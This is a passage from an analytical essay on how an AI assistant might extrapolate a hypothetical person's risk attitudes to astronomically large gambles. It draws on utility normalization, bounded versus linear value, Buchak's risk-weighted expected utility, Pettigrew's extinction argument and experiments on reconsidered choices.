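If the assistant can't tell whether Mara's γ is 0.9 or 1.1, it could give each a probability of one half and choose the option with the higher average expected utility. Boutilier (2003) calls this quantity expected expected utility and points out that the resulting decisions depend on how each utility function is represented. Multiplying a utility function by 1,000 doesn't change the choices it implies on its own, but it gives that function 1,000 times as much weight in an average. The assistant therefore needs to put both functions on a common scale, which Mara's choices don't determine.

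One natural scale makes an extra dollar worth the same on both curves at her present wealth. With utility set to 0 at w = 1, the curves are then

(w^0.1 − 1)/0.1 for γ = 0.9 and (1 − w^(−0.1))/0.1 for γ = 1.1.

On another natural scale, both curves run from 0 at her present resources to 1 at the large prize. The table shows each option's expected utility on both scales.

| Scale | Option | γ = 0.9 | γ = 1.1 | Average |
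|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal marginal utility at present wealth | Sure | 990 | 9.9 | 500 |
| Equal marginal utility at present wealth | Risky | 49,995 | 5.0 | 25,000 |
| Equal range up to the large prize | Sure | 0.0099 | 0.9901 | 0.5 |
| Equal range up to the large prize | Risky | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

On the first scale, the risky option wins by a factor of 50, and it would still win if the assistant were 99.98% sure that Mara's γ was 1.1. On the second scale, the options tie, and the sure option would win if the assistant gave γ = 1.1 even slightly more probability.

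The result depends entirely on the point at which the curves are assumed to agree. If the assistant equalized marginal utility at 10^20 times Mara's resources instead of at her present wealth, the options would tie, and at 10^40 times, the sure option would win easily. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, describe the same problem for moral theories. Total utilitarianism judges a population by its total wellbeing and average utilitarianism by its average. If the two theories are assumed to agree about worlds with a single person, total utilitarianism determines nearly every real choice about population, even for someone who thinks it is probably false, whereas if they are assumed to agree about worlds with 10^100 people, average utilitarianism determines nearly all of them.

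They propose giving equally likely theories an equal say, and tentatively conclude that the best way to do this is to give every theory the same variance across the available options. This leaves open which options to include. If the assistant uses only the two in the test gamble, the difference between them becomes equally large on both curves, so the more probable curve wins, regardless of how much is at stake on each. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject this approach, partly because it can recommend A over B, B over C and C over A in different decisions. They prefer to include every decision a person might face, weighted by its prior probability. If nearly all the weight falls on everyday decisions, the two curves are scaled almost as they are when marginal utility is set equal at present wealth, and the risky option wins. If astronomical decisions get enough weight, the result moves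 toward a tie. *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a forum post about related work with the same three philosophers, reports that they found no clear winner among such methods.

Averaging certainty equivalents avoids the problem of units, because certainty equivalents are amounts of money. *Equilibrium Investment with Random Risk Aversion* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) uses this method, taken from Desmettre and Steffensen, for an investor who is unsure of her own γ. In the test gamble, the average for the risky option is about 5 × 10^36 times Mara's resources, so the risky option beats the sure one even more decisively than before. A probability of 1 in 10^16 that her γ is 0.9 would be enough for the risky option to win.

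The bolder candidate dominates in ordinary investing too, though more gently. In the model of Cheng and colleagues, the investor behaves as if her γ were a weighted average of the candidates, in which each candidate has weight

e^(−γv/2)

multiplied by its probability, and v is the total variance of the returns still ahead. Suppose her γ is equally likely to be 1 or 5, and her investments will fluctuate by 20% a year for 25 years, so that v = 1. Her effective γ is then about 1.5 instead of 3. It rises toward 3 as the end approaches, so she holds more in shares early on and less later, although her attitude never changed. Averaging certainty equivalents can also lead her to abandon a plan she made earlier without having learned anything new, and for this reason Cheng and colleagues look for plans that she would have no reason to abandon.

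One could average the certainty equivalents in a less lopsided way. *Robust Decisions for Heterogeneous Agents via Certainty Equivalents* (2021) considers a planner who chooses for people with different values of γ. The planner calculates each person's certainty equivalent c, then averages c^(1−η)/(1−η), or log c when η = 1, where η measures aversion to inequality between people. If the assistant treats the two possible values of Mara's γ like two people, the risky option wins when η is below 1, the sure option wins when η is above 1, and they tie when η is exactly 1. The choice now depends on η, just as it originally depended on γ. Between real people, η can express a concern for fairness, but it is hard to see how a choice could be unfair to a possible value of γ.

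### What a bounded or an unbounded tail assumes

The assistant could stop looking for one formula for the whole curve and make a separate assumption about the top of it. Suppose Mara's answers fit a logarithm perfectly up to 20 times her present resources. The assistant can continue the curve smoothly from there with any value of γ.

| γ above 20 times present resources | Certainty equivalent of the risky option, as a multiple of present resources |
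|---|---|
| 2 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 10^20 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 × 10^39 |

The curves differ in the level of resources at which Mara's utility is halfway between that of her present life and that of the large prize. That level is the certainty equivalent of an even chance between the two. If her utility at 10^20 times her resources is more than halfway, she should have the sure option.

An upper limit on Mara's utility doesn't determine which option is better for her unless one also knows how soon she approaches it. The curve w/(w + 10^30) never rises above 1, but it barely rises at all until her resources approach 10^30 times what she has now, so the risky option has the higher expected utility. The curve log(1 + log w) has no limit, but it rises so slowly that an even chance of the large prize is worth only about 5,700 times her present resources. An assistant that uses a bounded curve to justify the sure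 option is therefore also assuming that Mara's uses for resources mostly run out before 10^20 times what she has now. There may be moral reasons to choose a bounded curve or a straight one, but they depend on what the resources are for, which everyday gambles don't reveal.

A curve that reaches its limit early also makes her extremely cautious once she has a lot. With γ = 2 throughout, she would choose the sure option over a gamble for the large prize if the gamble had even a 1 in 10^19 chance of leaving her where she is now. She would give up a 10^20-fold increase to avoid a risk far smaller than the risk of crossing a road.

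Unbounded curves have the opposite problem. However small the chance of winning, some prize is large enough that Mara would prefer the gamble to a sure 10^20 times her resources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists infinite or unbounded value among four major challenges to expected utility theory. Physical limits reduce the problem, because all the starlight within reach is only about 470 times the large prize. On a logarithmic curve, Mara would need at least a 47% chance of getting all of it to give up the sure option. She would accept a chance of 1 in 190 with γ = 0.9, and 1 in 200 billion with γ = 0.5.

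## Separating the worth of resources from the attitude to risk

Any single curve the assistant fits to Mara's choices combines what resources are worth to her with how she feels about risk. These may change in different ways as the stakes rise, so the assistant should ask about them separately. It can ask what she would want done with 10^20 or 10^40 times her present resources, and whether she would turn down a good gamble even if she valued every part of the prize equally.

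### What Mara would do with the resources

For most of what people buy for themselves, having more stops mattering long before their income reaches 10^20 times a middle-class income. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) mentions some selfish wishes that more resources could keep satisfying further, such as living as long as possible or owning cosmic resources in the way that a stamp collector wants to own stamps. A wish to be richer than other people levels off, because nobody can do better than being the richest. In Forethought's informal polls, people generally would not accept a 50% chance of death for an indefinitely long life of the best possible experiences. This suggests that even a very long life has limited appeal, but the respondents may have just been unwilling to risk dying.

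Mara's hopes for other people could grow much further. At her own standard of living, the sure option could support 10^20 people and the large prize 10^40. Forethought discusses the idea that most people's preferences have the form

U = f(x) + g(y),

where x is what a person spends on herself and y is what she spends on moral goods. The function f levels off quickly, while g is close to a straight line.

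A small g would have no visible effect on everyday choices but would still determine the choice in the test gamble. Suppose f(x) = 1 − 1/x, which is the CRRA curve with γ = 2 shifted up by 1, and g(y) = εy for a tiny ε, with x and y measured in multiples of Mara's present resources. Another unit adds about 1/x² if she spends it on herself and ε if she gives it away, so she keeps everything until she has 1/√ε times her present resources. If ε is 10^−12, she gives nothing away until she is a million times richer. With $300,000, she chooses exactly as a person with γ = 2 who cares about nobody else would. Yet the sure option is worth about 10^8 to her and the risky option about 5 × 10^27.

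The risky option has the higher expected utility whenever ε is above 10^−40, which is also the level at which Mara would start giving away part of the sure option. So if she would give any of it to a purpose whose value grows in proportion to resources, and she doesn't dislike risk as such, the assistant should gamble.

The assistant could learn from her charitable giving that she cares about other people, but it would learn little about the shape of g. A $100 donation is so small compared with the world's needs that its value would look proportional to its size even if her concern levelled off at some enormous scale. The assistant has to ask her what she thinks vast resources would be good for, and philosophers disagree about that.

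### The case for linear value

On a linear view, twice the resources are worth twice as much if they are used equally well. According to total utilitarianism, the best-known example, an extra happy life is worth just as much no matter how many others there are.

Bostrom uses this reasoning to estimate how many potential lives are lost by delaying space settlement. He supposes that ten billion people could live around an average star. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars, so it could hold 10^23 people. On these figures, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. If computers could run human minds, his estimate rises to about 10^29 lives per second.

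His conclusion doesn't require utilitarianism. It also follows if what matters is friendship, character or the appreciation of beauty, provided that one person's good doesn't count for less because other people also have it, and future goods don't count for less because they come later. Even if some goods, such as diversity, yield less and less as the population grows, the conclusion holds as long as one important good keeps growing, just as the straight part of Mara's utility dominated the part that levelled off.

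If value is linear in resources, the risky option in the test gamble has 5 × 10^19 times the expected value of the sure option. Value also depends on how well people use the resources. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that the best uses are probably worth far more than almost all others. But the gamble would still be better if only one part in 10^19 of the large prize went to something as good as the use of the sure option, and the rest did neither good nor harm.

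The same margin makes the linear view hard to accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who live on Earth or beyond it, happy, free and at peace, with nature restored and very little animal suffering. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so on a linear view an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible, and the common-sense utopia would achieve far less. On this view, a gamble with a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and a 99.999% chance of extinction would therefore be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

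### The case for an upper limit

People who find that choice wrong may prefer a bounded view, which sets a limit on how valuable an outcome can be. It also avoids the problems that tiny chances of enormous prizes cause for unbounded curves.

To match common sense, the limit has to be low by cosmic standards. Moorhouse and MacAskill consider versions in which the common-sense utopia is at least halfway to the limit. At Mara's standard of living, the sure option could support a billion times as many people as that utopia contains. Someone with this view would gain little more from the large prize than from the sure option, so the assistant should choose the sure option.

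However, the effect of the limit depends greatly on what it applies to. Most naturally, it would apply to the value of the whole universe. But the universe probably contains other civilizations, and anything people from Earth do may be a tiny addition to the total. The curve is almost straight over such a small range, so a person with this view would act as if value were linear. Suppose Mara applied the γ = 2 curve to all the resources in good use anywhere in the universe, instead of only to her own. If other civilizations were already making good use of more than 10^20 times her present resources, which is far less than the output of one star, she would prefer the risky option.

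The philosophers Tarsney and Thomas make a more general argument of this kind, that the existing population may be large enough to make many views that don't simply add up value behave in practice like ones that do. Forethought considers this dependence on the rest of the universe a defect of bounded views, because the value of ancient societies or alien civilizations should not affect what is best to do today.

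The limit could instead apply only to the difference humanity makes. Moorhouse and MacAskill object that such a view can favor an option that is stochastically dominated in terms of total goodness.

The view that value has an upper limit also has trouble with suffering. One could apply separate limits to the good and the bad in the world. Then, if a civilization filled 10^22 star systems with flourishing and one with misery, the misery could cancel more than half the value of everything else, because the good had reached its limit long before. More resources would be dangerous on this view, since they leave more room for something to go wrong. Alternatively, one could subtract the bad from the good and then apply a single limit to the result. A million galaxies of flourishing and a million equally bad galaxies would then be worth nothing together, but adding one common-sense utopia around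 a single star would make the whole arrangement mostly great.

Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that few plausible views make a modest future nearly as good as the best one. But their arguments are about which view is right, and Mara may hold a bounded view despite its problems. If she has never heard the objections, the assistant has reason to raise them with her before relying on her answer.

She may also be unsure whether value has a limit. The assistant then has to put a linear view and a bounded view on a common scale, as it did with γ = 0.9 and γ = 1.1. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject a scale that makes the difference in value between extinction and the best reachable future the same on both views. They point out that around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realize that the reachable universe was over a billion times larger than people had thought. On such a scale, this discovery should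 have cut the linear view's influence on a familiar choice to less than a billionth of what it was. They find this absurd, because the linear view gives scale the most weight and so shouldn't become irrelevant when people learn that more is at stake. On the scales they find more plausible, the linear view has the greater influence when every outcome is better than extinction.

### If our universe is small

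Resources that look astronomical to Mara could be tiny compared with what exists elsewhere. In *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?*, Dai connects this to the moral parliament, Bostrom and Ord's model in which a person's different moral views have votes and can trade them.

Suppose one part of Mara values resources linearly and another part is easily satisfied. Before either knows what kind of universe she lives in, the linear part would trade its votes in small universes for votes in enormous ones, where nearly everything it cares about is at stake. The easily satisfied part would accept, because it needs only a little in any universe. If universes with vastly more computing capacity than ours are possible, ours counts as small. The easily satisfied part should then decide here, and it would choose the sure option.

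Nobody ever made this trade, and it is unclear why Mara should act as if she had. In the later post *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai accepts that a total utilitarian may reject the argument, and considers what else such a person could care about. Our universe might be a simulation inside a much richer one, and our descendants might find a way to influence what happens there. A superintelligence could use some of our universe's resources to work out whether this is possible and wise. Dai concludes that a total utilitarian should worry most about humanity's philosophical competence, since a mistake in such reasoning could waste more than our universe contains.

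If Mara agreed, the large prize might matter less to her even though her values were linear. She would need enough computing power and good judgment to do the research, and the sure option might provide both. But if success would let her use this universe's resources to gain even more elsewhere, the larger prize could still matter. Her past choices about money don't show which possibility she believes in.

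### Disliking risk as such

Moorhouse and MacAskill use gambles to measure value. They count one future as more than twice as good as another if a 50% chance of the first and a 50% chance of extinction is better than the second for certain. This definition suits a view that satisfies the axioms of expected utility. If a person dislikes risk as such, it would understate how valuable she thinks the best futures are. Expected utility theory gives her the same kind of concave curve as Hansson's gambler, whose only reason was that he had no use for more copies of a book.

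Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarizes a theory that distinguishes the two cases. Expected utility starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the probability of getting at least that much. Buchak replaces that probability p with r(p), where r is the person's risk function. If the outcomes from worst to best are x₁, …, xₙ, with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, the risk-weighted expected utility is

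u(x₁) + Σ r(pᵢ + … + pₙ) · [u(xᵢ) − u(xᵢ₋₁)],

with the sum running from i = 2 to n. The risk function never falls as p rises, and it goes from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement that the person has only a 50% chance of getting counts for a quarter of its value instead of half.

One of Buchak's examples is a choice between a dull, stable job worth 4 units of utility and a start-up with four possible results. The start-up has a 20% chance of being worth 1, a 50% chance of 4, a 29% chance of 6 and a 1% chance of 7. Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the stable job. With r(p) = p², it is worth

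1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10,

so a person with that risk function takes the stable job.

Now suppose Mara's utility is linear in money and her risk function is p². Her coin flip is worth

−100 + ¼ × 210 = −$47.50,

so she refuses it. She would refuse it with a much milder risk function too, as long as r(½) is below 100/210, or about 0.476. But she would risk $1,000 for any gain above $3,000, because −1,000 + ¼ × (1,000 + 3,000) is exactly zero. Her caution about $100 no longer implies absurd caution about larger sums. This holds only if she judges the flip apart from her other risks, since the earlier results about other theories and background risk still apply.

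In the test gamble with linear value, the risk function cuts the large prize to a quarter of its value, or 2.5 × 10^39 times her present resources. This is still vastly more than the sure option's 10^20. She would choose the sure option only if r(½) were below 10^−20. Someone that cautious would not risk $100 on a coin flip unless she could win at least about $10^22.

The result changes if the chance of the large prize is 10^−15 instead of one half. The gamble's average payoff is then 10^25 times Mara's resources, so with linear value and no dislike of risk she should take it. With r(p) = p², the chance counts as 10^−30 and the gamble is worth only 10^10 times her resources, so she should take the sure 10^20 times her resources. The table shows how this depends on what resources are worth to her. Each entry is the certainty equivalent of the gamble as a multiple of her present resources,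 and she should gamble if the entry is above 10^20.

| Worth of resources | Even chance, r(p) = p | Even chance, r(p) = p² | Chance of 10^−15, r(p) = p | Chance of 10^−15, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 5 × 10^39 | 2.5 × 10^39 | 10^25 | 10^10 |
| Logarithmic | 10^20 | 10^10 | about 1 | about 1 |
| Bounded, γ = 2 | 2 | 1.33 | about 1 | about 1 |

At even odds, the choice between a gamble and a sure option depends on the worth of resources, unless that worth grows roughly logarithmically, in which case even a slight dislike of risk favors the sure option. For long shots, the choice depends on the risk function, provided that resources are worth enough to make the gamble attractive before the attitude to risk is considered.

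Separating the two also weakens the intuitive case for an upper limit on value. Forethought's authors would not give up a guaranteed common-sense utopia for a 0.1% chance of any possible future, with extinction otherwise. If they are neutral about risk, they must think the best future is less than 1,000 times as good as the utopia. But if they weight probabilities by r(p) = p², the 0.1% chance counts as one in a million, so they could think the best future is hundreds of thousands of times as good and still refuse. Their intuition may come from a dislike of risking extinction for a small chance of something better.

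### Whether one risk function holds at every scale

Because a risk function depends on probabilities and not on the size of the prize, it seems the assistant could learn it from small choices and apply it to large ones. Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, questions whether it should be the same at every scale. He compares two gambles with the same probabilities. In one, a person could gain or lose 10 units of utility, about the value of an unexpected $100. In the other, she could gain or lose a billion units, and losing could mean a slow death by torture. Buchak's theory requires the same risk function for both, but Armendt doubts that it would be irrational to be more cautious about the second.

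He doesn't offer a rival theory, and Buchak's axioms imply a single risk function for each person. Still, anyone who shares his doubt has no reason to expect Mara's caution about coin flips to carry over to gambles with galaxies. If the odds are even and value is linear, this hardly matters, because r(½) would have to fall by about 19 orders of magnitude to change the choice. A much smaller change could reverse the decision about a long shot.

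Even if one function holds at every scale, we can learn only its value at one half from coin flips. Suppose r(p) is p/2 up to a probability of one half and then rises in a straight line to 1. It equals ¼ at one half, as p² does, so the two agree on every coin flip at any stakes. But it gives a chance of 10^−15 a weight of 5 × 10^−16, which makes the long shot worth 5 × 10^24 times Mara's resources, so she should take it. The assistant therefore has to extrapolate from ordinary probabilities to tiny ones instead of from small stakes to large ones.

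The assistant could ask Mara about smaller chances, and insurance and lotteries give some evidence, but that evidence is confusing. Armendt notes that people who turn down favorable coin flips also buy lottery tickets, as if a small chance of winning counted for more than its probability. Such a person might accept long shots that even an expected utility maximizer would refuse. No single risk function fits everything people do with gains and losses, and Buchak doesn't claim that one does, because her theory is about rational choice. The assistant would have to decide which of Mara's choices to treat as mistakes before it could estimate r.

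### Whether utility already includes the attitude to risk

Many defenders of expected utility think a separate risk function is unnecessary. They say that if Mara would feel regret after passing up a sure prize and winning nothing, then that outcome is worse than having nothing without regret, and her utilities should reflect this. Once they do, what she values accounts for her caution, and she can take the sure prize and still maximize expected utility.

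The debate often centers on a pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais. Most people prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer $1 million for sure to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Suppose winning nothing has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of v. Under expected utility, the first preference requires v to be above 1.1 and the second requires it to be below 1.1, so no utility curve over money fits both. With r(p) = p², both preferences are consistent with any v between 1.21 and 2.99.

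Counting regret as part of the outcome in the 1% chance of getting nothing also removes the conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two worries about this approach. First, if an analyst may always add whatever feature makes a choice fit expected utility theory, the theory no longer rules anything out. Second, the approach requires preferences about impossible outcomes, such as getting nothing for certain and regretting a sure million that was never offered.

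Stefánsson and Bradley, who object to a separate risk function, take a position in between. On their view, a person can care about chances themselves, so a 50% chance of $100 need not be worth exactly half as much to her as $100. She still chooses the option she expects to be most desirable, but her dislike of risk affects how desirable she finds each option.

Buchak's critics also worry that people who follow her theory may turn down free information or make plans that they later abandon. That would be awkward for an assistant making a long series of decisions. Buchak replies that none of these arguments shows that only expected utility maximizers are rational.

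Choosing between these theories would not be enough to settle the test gamble. An assistant that uses expected utility can count regret as part of an outcome, but it must then estimate how bad Mara's regret would be if she missed a sure option of 10^20 times her resources. If it would be about as bad as other painful regrets, and value is linear in resources, the gamble still has far higher expected utility. If regret grew with the size of the missed prize, the assistant would need to know how fast. Either way, it has to find out separately what Mara would do with the resources and how much the risk itself bothers her.

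### Risk aversion and humanity's survival

Risk functions can also matter a great deal when some outcomes are terrible. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) applies Buchak's theory to longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are those that give humanity a long and good future. The table shows the four futures in his model, where one unit of value is a year of human life at an extraordinarily high level of happiness.

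| Future | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy, a billion years with ten billion people | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Long and mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A donor can support a charity that lowers the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000, or one that works for a peaceful end to humanity and raises that probability by the same amount. The probabilities of the other futures change in proportion. Under expected utility, supporting the first charity adds about a billion units, because the long happy future is 100 times as likely as the long miserable one.

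Now suppose the donor's risk function is r(p) = p^1.5. This makes her indifferent between about 35 birds for sure and an even chance of seeing 100 birds or none, so Pettigrew calls her moderately risk averse. The small chance of the long happy future adds only about 3.2 × 10^11 units, while the chance of the long miserable one takes away about 1.5 × 10^12. Preventing extinction makes both more likely in the same proportion, so by her standards it does more harm than good, and she should support the charity that hastens extinction. With Pettigrew's numbers, this happens whenever the exponent is above about 1.41, and Mara's is 2.

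One could reply that the model leaves out much of what makes the future good, such as art and science. Adding these goods to the long happy future can reverse the result when the exponent is 1.5, but when it is 1.6, even making that future eight times as valuable doesn't reverse it. Pettigrew also doesn't think that humanity's mere existence makes up for misery. He thinks people value humanity's existence because of the good things humans could do, and in the miserable future humans don't do those things.

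The most effective reply within the model is that a donor could also try to make the future better, instead of only making it more likely. At an exponent of 1.5, modestly improving the odds of the better futures is enough to make the charity that prevents extinction the better choice. But at an exponent of 2, Pettigrew finds cases in which even a large improvement is not enough. He also grants that the charity working for a peaceful end could spend part of its money on the same improvements.

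Another objection is that risk-averse moral choice can override what everyone affected wants. Pettigrew shows that maximizing expected total wellbeing can do this too if people can differ in their attitudes to risk. Many readers will instead reject one of the argument's premises because its conclusion is so alarming. Pettigrew expects this and doesn't say what conclusion to draw.

Someone with a bounded view would still face the problem if they rejected the risk function. Forethought points out that if the value of good things has a low limit and the badness of suffering has none, the worst possible future is more than 10^22 times as bad as the best is good. A 1 in 10^22 chance of that worst future would then make humanity's survival bad on average, even for someone who is neutral about risk.

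Someone could put 10^40 times Mara's resources to terrible use, an outcome the test gamble leaves out. Suppose value is linear, the worst use of the prize is as bad as the best use is good, and the 50% chance of winning is split between these two uses. If Mara is neutral about risk, the gamble is worth taking as long as the overall chance of the worst use is below 25%. With r(p) = p², the limit is about 9%. So even if the assistant knew exactly what resources were worth to Mara and how much she disliked risk, it would also need to know who would control the prize.

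## Working out what the person would think on reflection

Mara has probably never asked herself whether value has an upper limit or how much weight a tiny chance deserves. Her first answers may be little more than guesses, and some will conflict. The assistant therefore needs her idealized attitude, the one she would hold after correcting her errors and thinking further under good conditions. Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020) built an experiment on this idea in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*. They assume that people's reconsidered choices are a better guide to their interests than their first answers, because reconsidering brings them somewhat closer to full deliberation without errors.

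### One round of reflection

The assistant could work in rounds. It would first try to correct plain errors by telling Mara the average payoff of each bet, describing each choice in more than one way, and asking again. Next it would show her what her answers imply about choices she hasn't considered. If she rejects an implication, she can change her original answer or the principle that leads from that answer to the implication. If she accepts the implication, she can keep both. The assistant would then give her the main arguments for and against the principles she relies on. Because each change may create a new conflict, the assistant would repeat these steps until a whole round changes nothing. Philosophers call the result of this mutual adjustment a reflective equilibrium.

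Suppose Mara says that, however rich or poor she was, she would refuse a coin flip that would lose her $100 or gain her $110. The assistant takes her through Rabin's proof that, under expected utility over final wealth, she must then also refuse a coin flip that would lose her $1,000 or gain her any sum. She finds that absurd, so she has to give up that judgment, her claim about the smaller bet, or expected utility over final wealth.

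| What Mara gives up | What her refusal of the flip then shows | What she still has to decide about the test gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing the flip at every level of wealth | A mistake, or a reluctance tied to her present situation | How much large resources are worth to her |
| Expected utility | That an even chance of an improvement counts for less than half of it | How much large resources are worth to her, and how much weight small chances get |
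| The idea that final wealth is what counts | That she dislikes losing what she has | What would count as a loss when both options make her vastly richer |

She could also keep all three and accept that she should refuse the $1,000 bet. But she would then have to prefer a sure $880 to a 50% chance of any prize, however large, and few people would keep that preference once they noticed it.

Whichever of the three she gives up, her refusal is no longer evidence about how quickly resources lose their worth. Reflecting on the small bet therefore removes a bad reason for choosing the sure option but doesn't give her a reason to gamble. She may need more than one round of reflection. If she gives up expected utility but still cares only about final wealth, the assistant should show her Safra and Segal's result that many alternatives to expected utility have the same problem.

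The assistant should also ask what attitude to risk Mara wants it to use on her behalf. In *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), Thoma notes that a cautious person might like or tolerate a more daring agent. Mara could remain as cautious after reflection as she was before and still tell the assistant to be bolder than she is.

### What people change when they see a conflict

Experiments show how people respond to such conflicts when the stakes are small. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) studied 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. They first offered each person rules that could choose between gambles for her. One was transitivity, which chooses A over C if she chooses A over B and B over C. Another was independence, which separates expected utility from theories such as Buchak's and says that someone who prefers A to B should still do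 so when the same third gamble is mixed into both in the same proportion. On average, 85% of people wanted a given rule to choose for them. Only about 10% wanted reversed versions of the rules, included to detect people who would agree to anything.

The participants then chose between gambles with prizes of up to $30, and often broke rules they had just endorsed. For each conflict, they could change their choices, drop the rule, do both or leave everything as it was. In 47% of the 468 conflicts they changed their choices to fit the rule, in 13% they dropped the rule, and in 37% they left the conflict in place. For independence alone, the figures were 34%, 16% and 47%. Tiredness may explain some of the unresolved conflicts. In a version of the experiment that produced more unresolved conflicts, people left 33% unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. The assistant should therefore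 not put Mara through the whole process in one sitting.

Benjamin and colleagues gave 596 Cornell University students the same hypothetical choices about retirement income, described in several ways, and showed them where their answers differed. Among the 237 who came back for another session two to four weeks later, inconsistencies fell from 22.4% of the possible number at the start to 8.4% at the end. Students changed consistent answers only 1.9% of the time and inconsistent ones 46% of the time, so they weren't simply reacting to the invitation to reconsider.

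When the students changed their answers, they moved toward the riskier option on average, but this may reflect fewer errors rather than greater boldness. In the statistical model that Benjamin and colleagues fitted, the typical γ is about 0.67 at the start and shows no clear change after that, while the variance of random errors falls by about 70%. Someone with a low γ who makes fewer errors will choose the riskier option more often. If Mara is like these students, reflection will make her answers steadier without moving them in a predictable direction. A γ of 0.67 would favor the risky option in the test gamble, but it comes from young people imagining retirement incomes, and the researchers warn that older people might change differently.

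The way researchers present a conflict can affect how people resolve it. Benjamin and colleagues told students that they had chosen one option in one question "but" a different one in another, and later thought "and" would have been more neutral. They also suspect that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design favored the axioms, because a simple rule looks attractive when nobody mentions a reason to break it.

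In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) used a design that makes such reasons easier to see. They dropped the reversed rules, showed people what each gamble would pay for the same random number, and let them reconsider all their choices, including those that fitted the rules. One gamble had a 20% chance of €30 and a 42% chance of €9. Another had the same chance of €30 but only a 38% chance of €9, so it was worse by any ordinary standard. But if the random number fell in a certain range, the worse gamble paid €30 and the better one paid nothing, so a person who expected to regret missing the €30 might choose the worse gamble on purpose.

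Herweg and colleagues found that about 70% of the violations they could clearly classify were intentional, meaning that the person kept breaking the rule and ultimately rejected it. This doesn't directly contradict the earlier result, because they also counted people who had never endorsed the rule, and they changed several parts of the design at once. But it does show that the share of violations classed as "mistakes" depends heavily on the procedure.

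The evidence is also weakest for independence, the axiom that matters most to Mara. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one axiom at a time. People revised their choices to fit a genuine rule more readily than to fit a reversed one for transitivity and for the rule that removing an unchosen option should make no difference. Bayle and colleagues found no robust effect for independence. They suggest that people may fail to recognize violations of the more complicated axioms even after someone points them out.

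Changing a choice to fit an axiom does not always show careful thought either. In an online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck measured how well participants resisted tempting wrong answers to short puzzles. Participants with below-average scores changed their choices to fit the independence axiom 36% of the time and dropped the axiom 17% of the time. For those with above-average scores, the figures were 27% and 30%. If Mara abandons her caution as soon as the assistant shows her an axiom, she may be deferring to the axiom without thinking it through.

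### Whether her caution should survive the long run

Mara is likely to meet the argument that her attitude to risk should make almost no practical difference, because she will face many risky choices in her life and good and bad luck will mostly cancel out. Thoma makes this argument against Buchak's theory in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run* (2019). If Samuelson's colleague has linear utility and the risk function r(p) = p², his single bet is worth −$25 to him, so he refuses it. But he should accept any series of three or more, and a series of 100 is worth more than $4,000 to him. Mara's flip is much less favorable, so with the same risk function she should accept a series only if it contains at least 141 flips.

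Thoma combines such results with resolute choice, the principle that a person should make each decision as her best overall plan requires. If Mara expects hundreds of bets like this one, her best plan is to accept them all, so she should accept this one. Mara could reply that she is free to consider each bet alone. Thoma answers that her risk function would then fit her choices only under one way of dividing up her decisions, and would not describe a steady attitude to risk. This is a serious problem for the assistant, which needs a steady attitude to extrapolate from.

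In *Can risk aversion survive the long run?*, Wilkinson proves general versions of the claim that risk-averse people come to agree with risk-neutral ones in the long run, but also finds large exceptions. A risk-averse person never comes to agree if the two options have the same average payoff, or if she has a CARA (constant absolute risk aversion) utility curve. In other cases, agreement can take a very long time. In one of Wilkinson's examples, someone chooses between curing one person of blindness for certain and a 1% chance of curing 101. If her utility is the square root of the number cured, she prefers the sure cure until she expects to face the choice more than 2,540 times. With logarithmic utility, the number is at least 5,060.

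For r(p) = p², Wilkinson gives a figure of 11 rounds, which appears to be a mistake. After 11 rounds, the sure option has cured 11 people. The gamble has a 10.5% chance of at least one success, which counts as 1.1%, so it is worth only about 1.1 cures. Buchak's formula requires about 320,000 rounds, which strengthens Wilkinson's case.

Wilkinson's most important exception for Mara concerns rare decisions with very high stakes. Suppose she has γ = 2 and must choose one option for a series of independent test gambles. She would choose the sure option for up to 72 gambles and the risky option for 73 or more. If she instead had linear value and r(p) = p², she would need more than ten billion repetitions to prefer a 10^−15 chance of the large prize to the sure option. She will face such a choice once, if ever, and no number of $100 flips would make up for a bad result. Long-run arguments therefore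 give her a good reason to accept the flip but very little reason to change her mind about the test gamble.

The argument from background risk, for which Wilkinson cites the philosopher Christian Tarsney, could have more force. Nothing in Mara's own life varies enough for background risk to affect the test gamble. But suppose she cares about the total amount of good in the universe and thinks it grows in proportion to resources. Her uncertainty about how much good life elsewhere contributes could easily exceed the value of 1% of the Sun's output, which is already several times the sure option. If this uncertainty had thick enough tails, the risky option would dominate, and caution about the total would no longer support the sure option. She could avoid this conclusion by saying that she is cautious about the difference her own choice makes, not about the total, so the assistant should ask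 her which she means.

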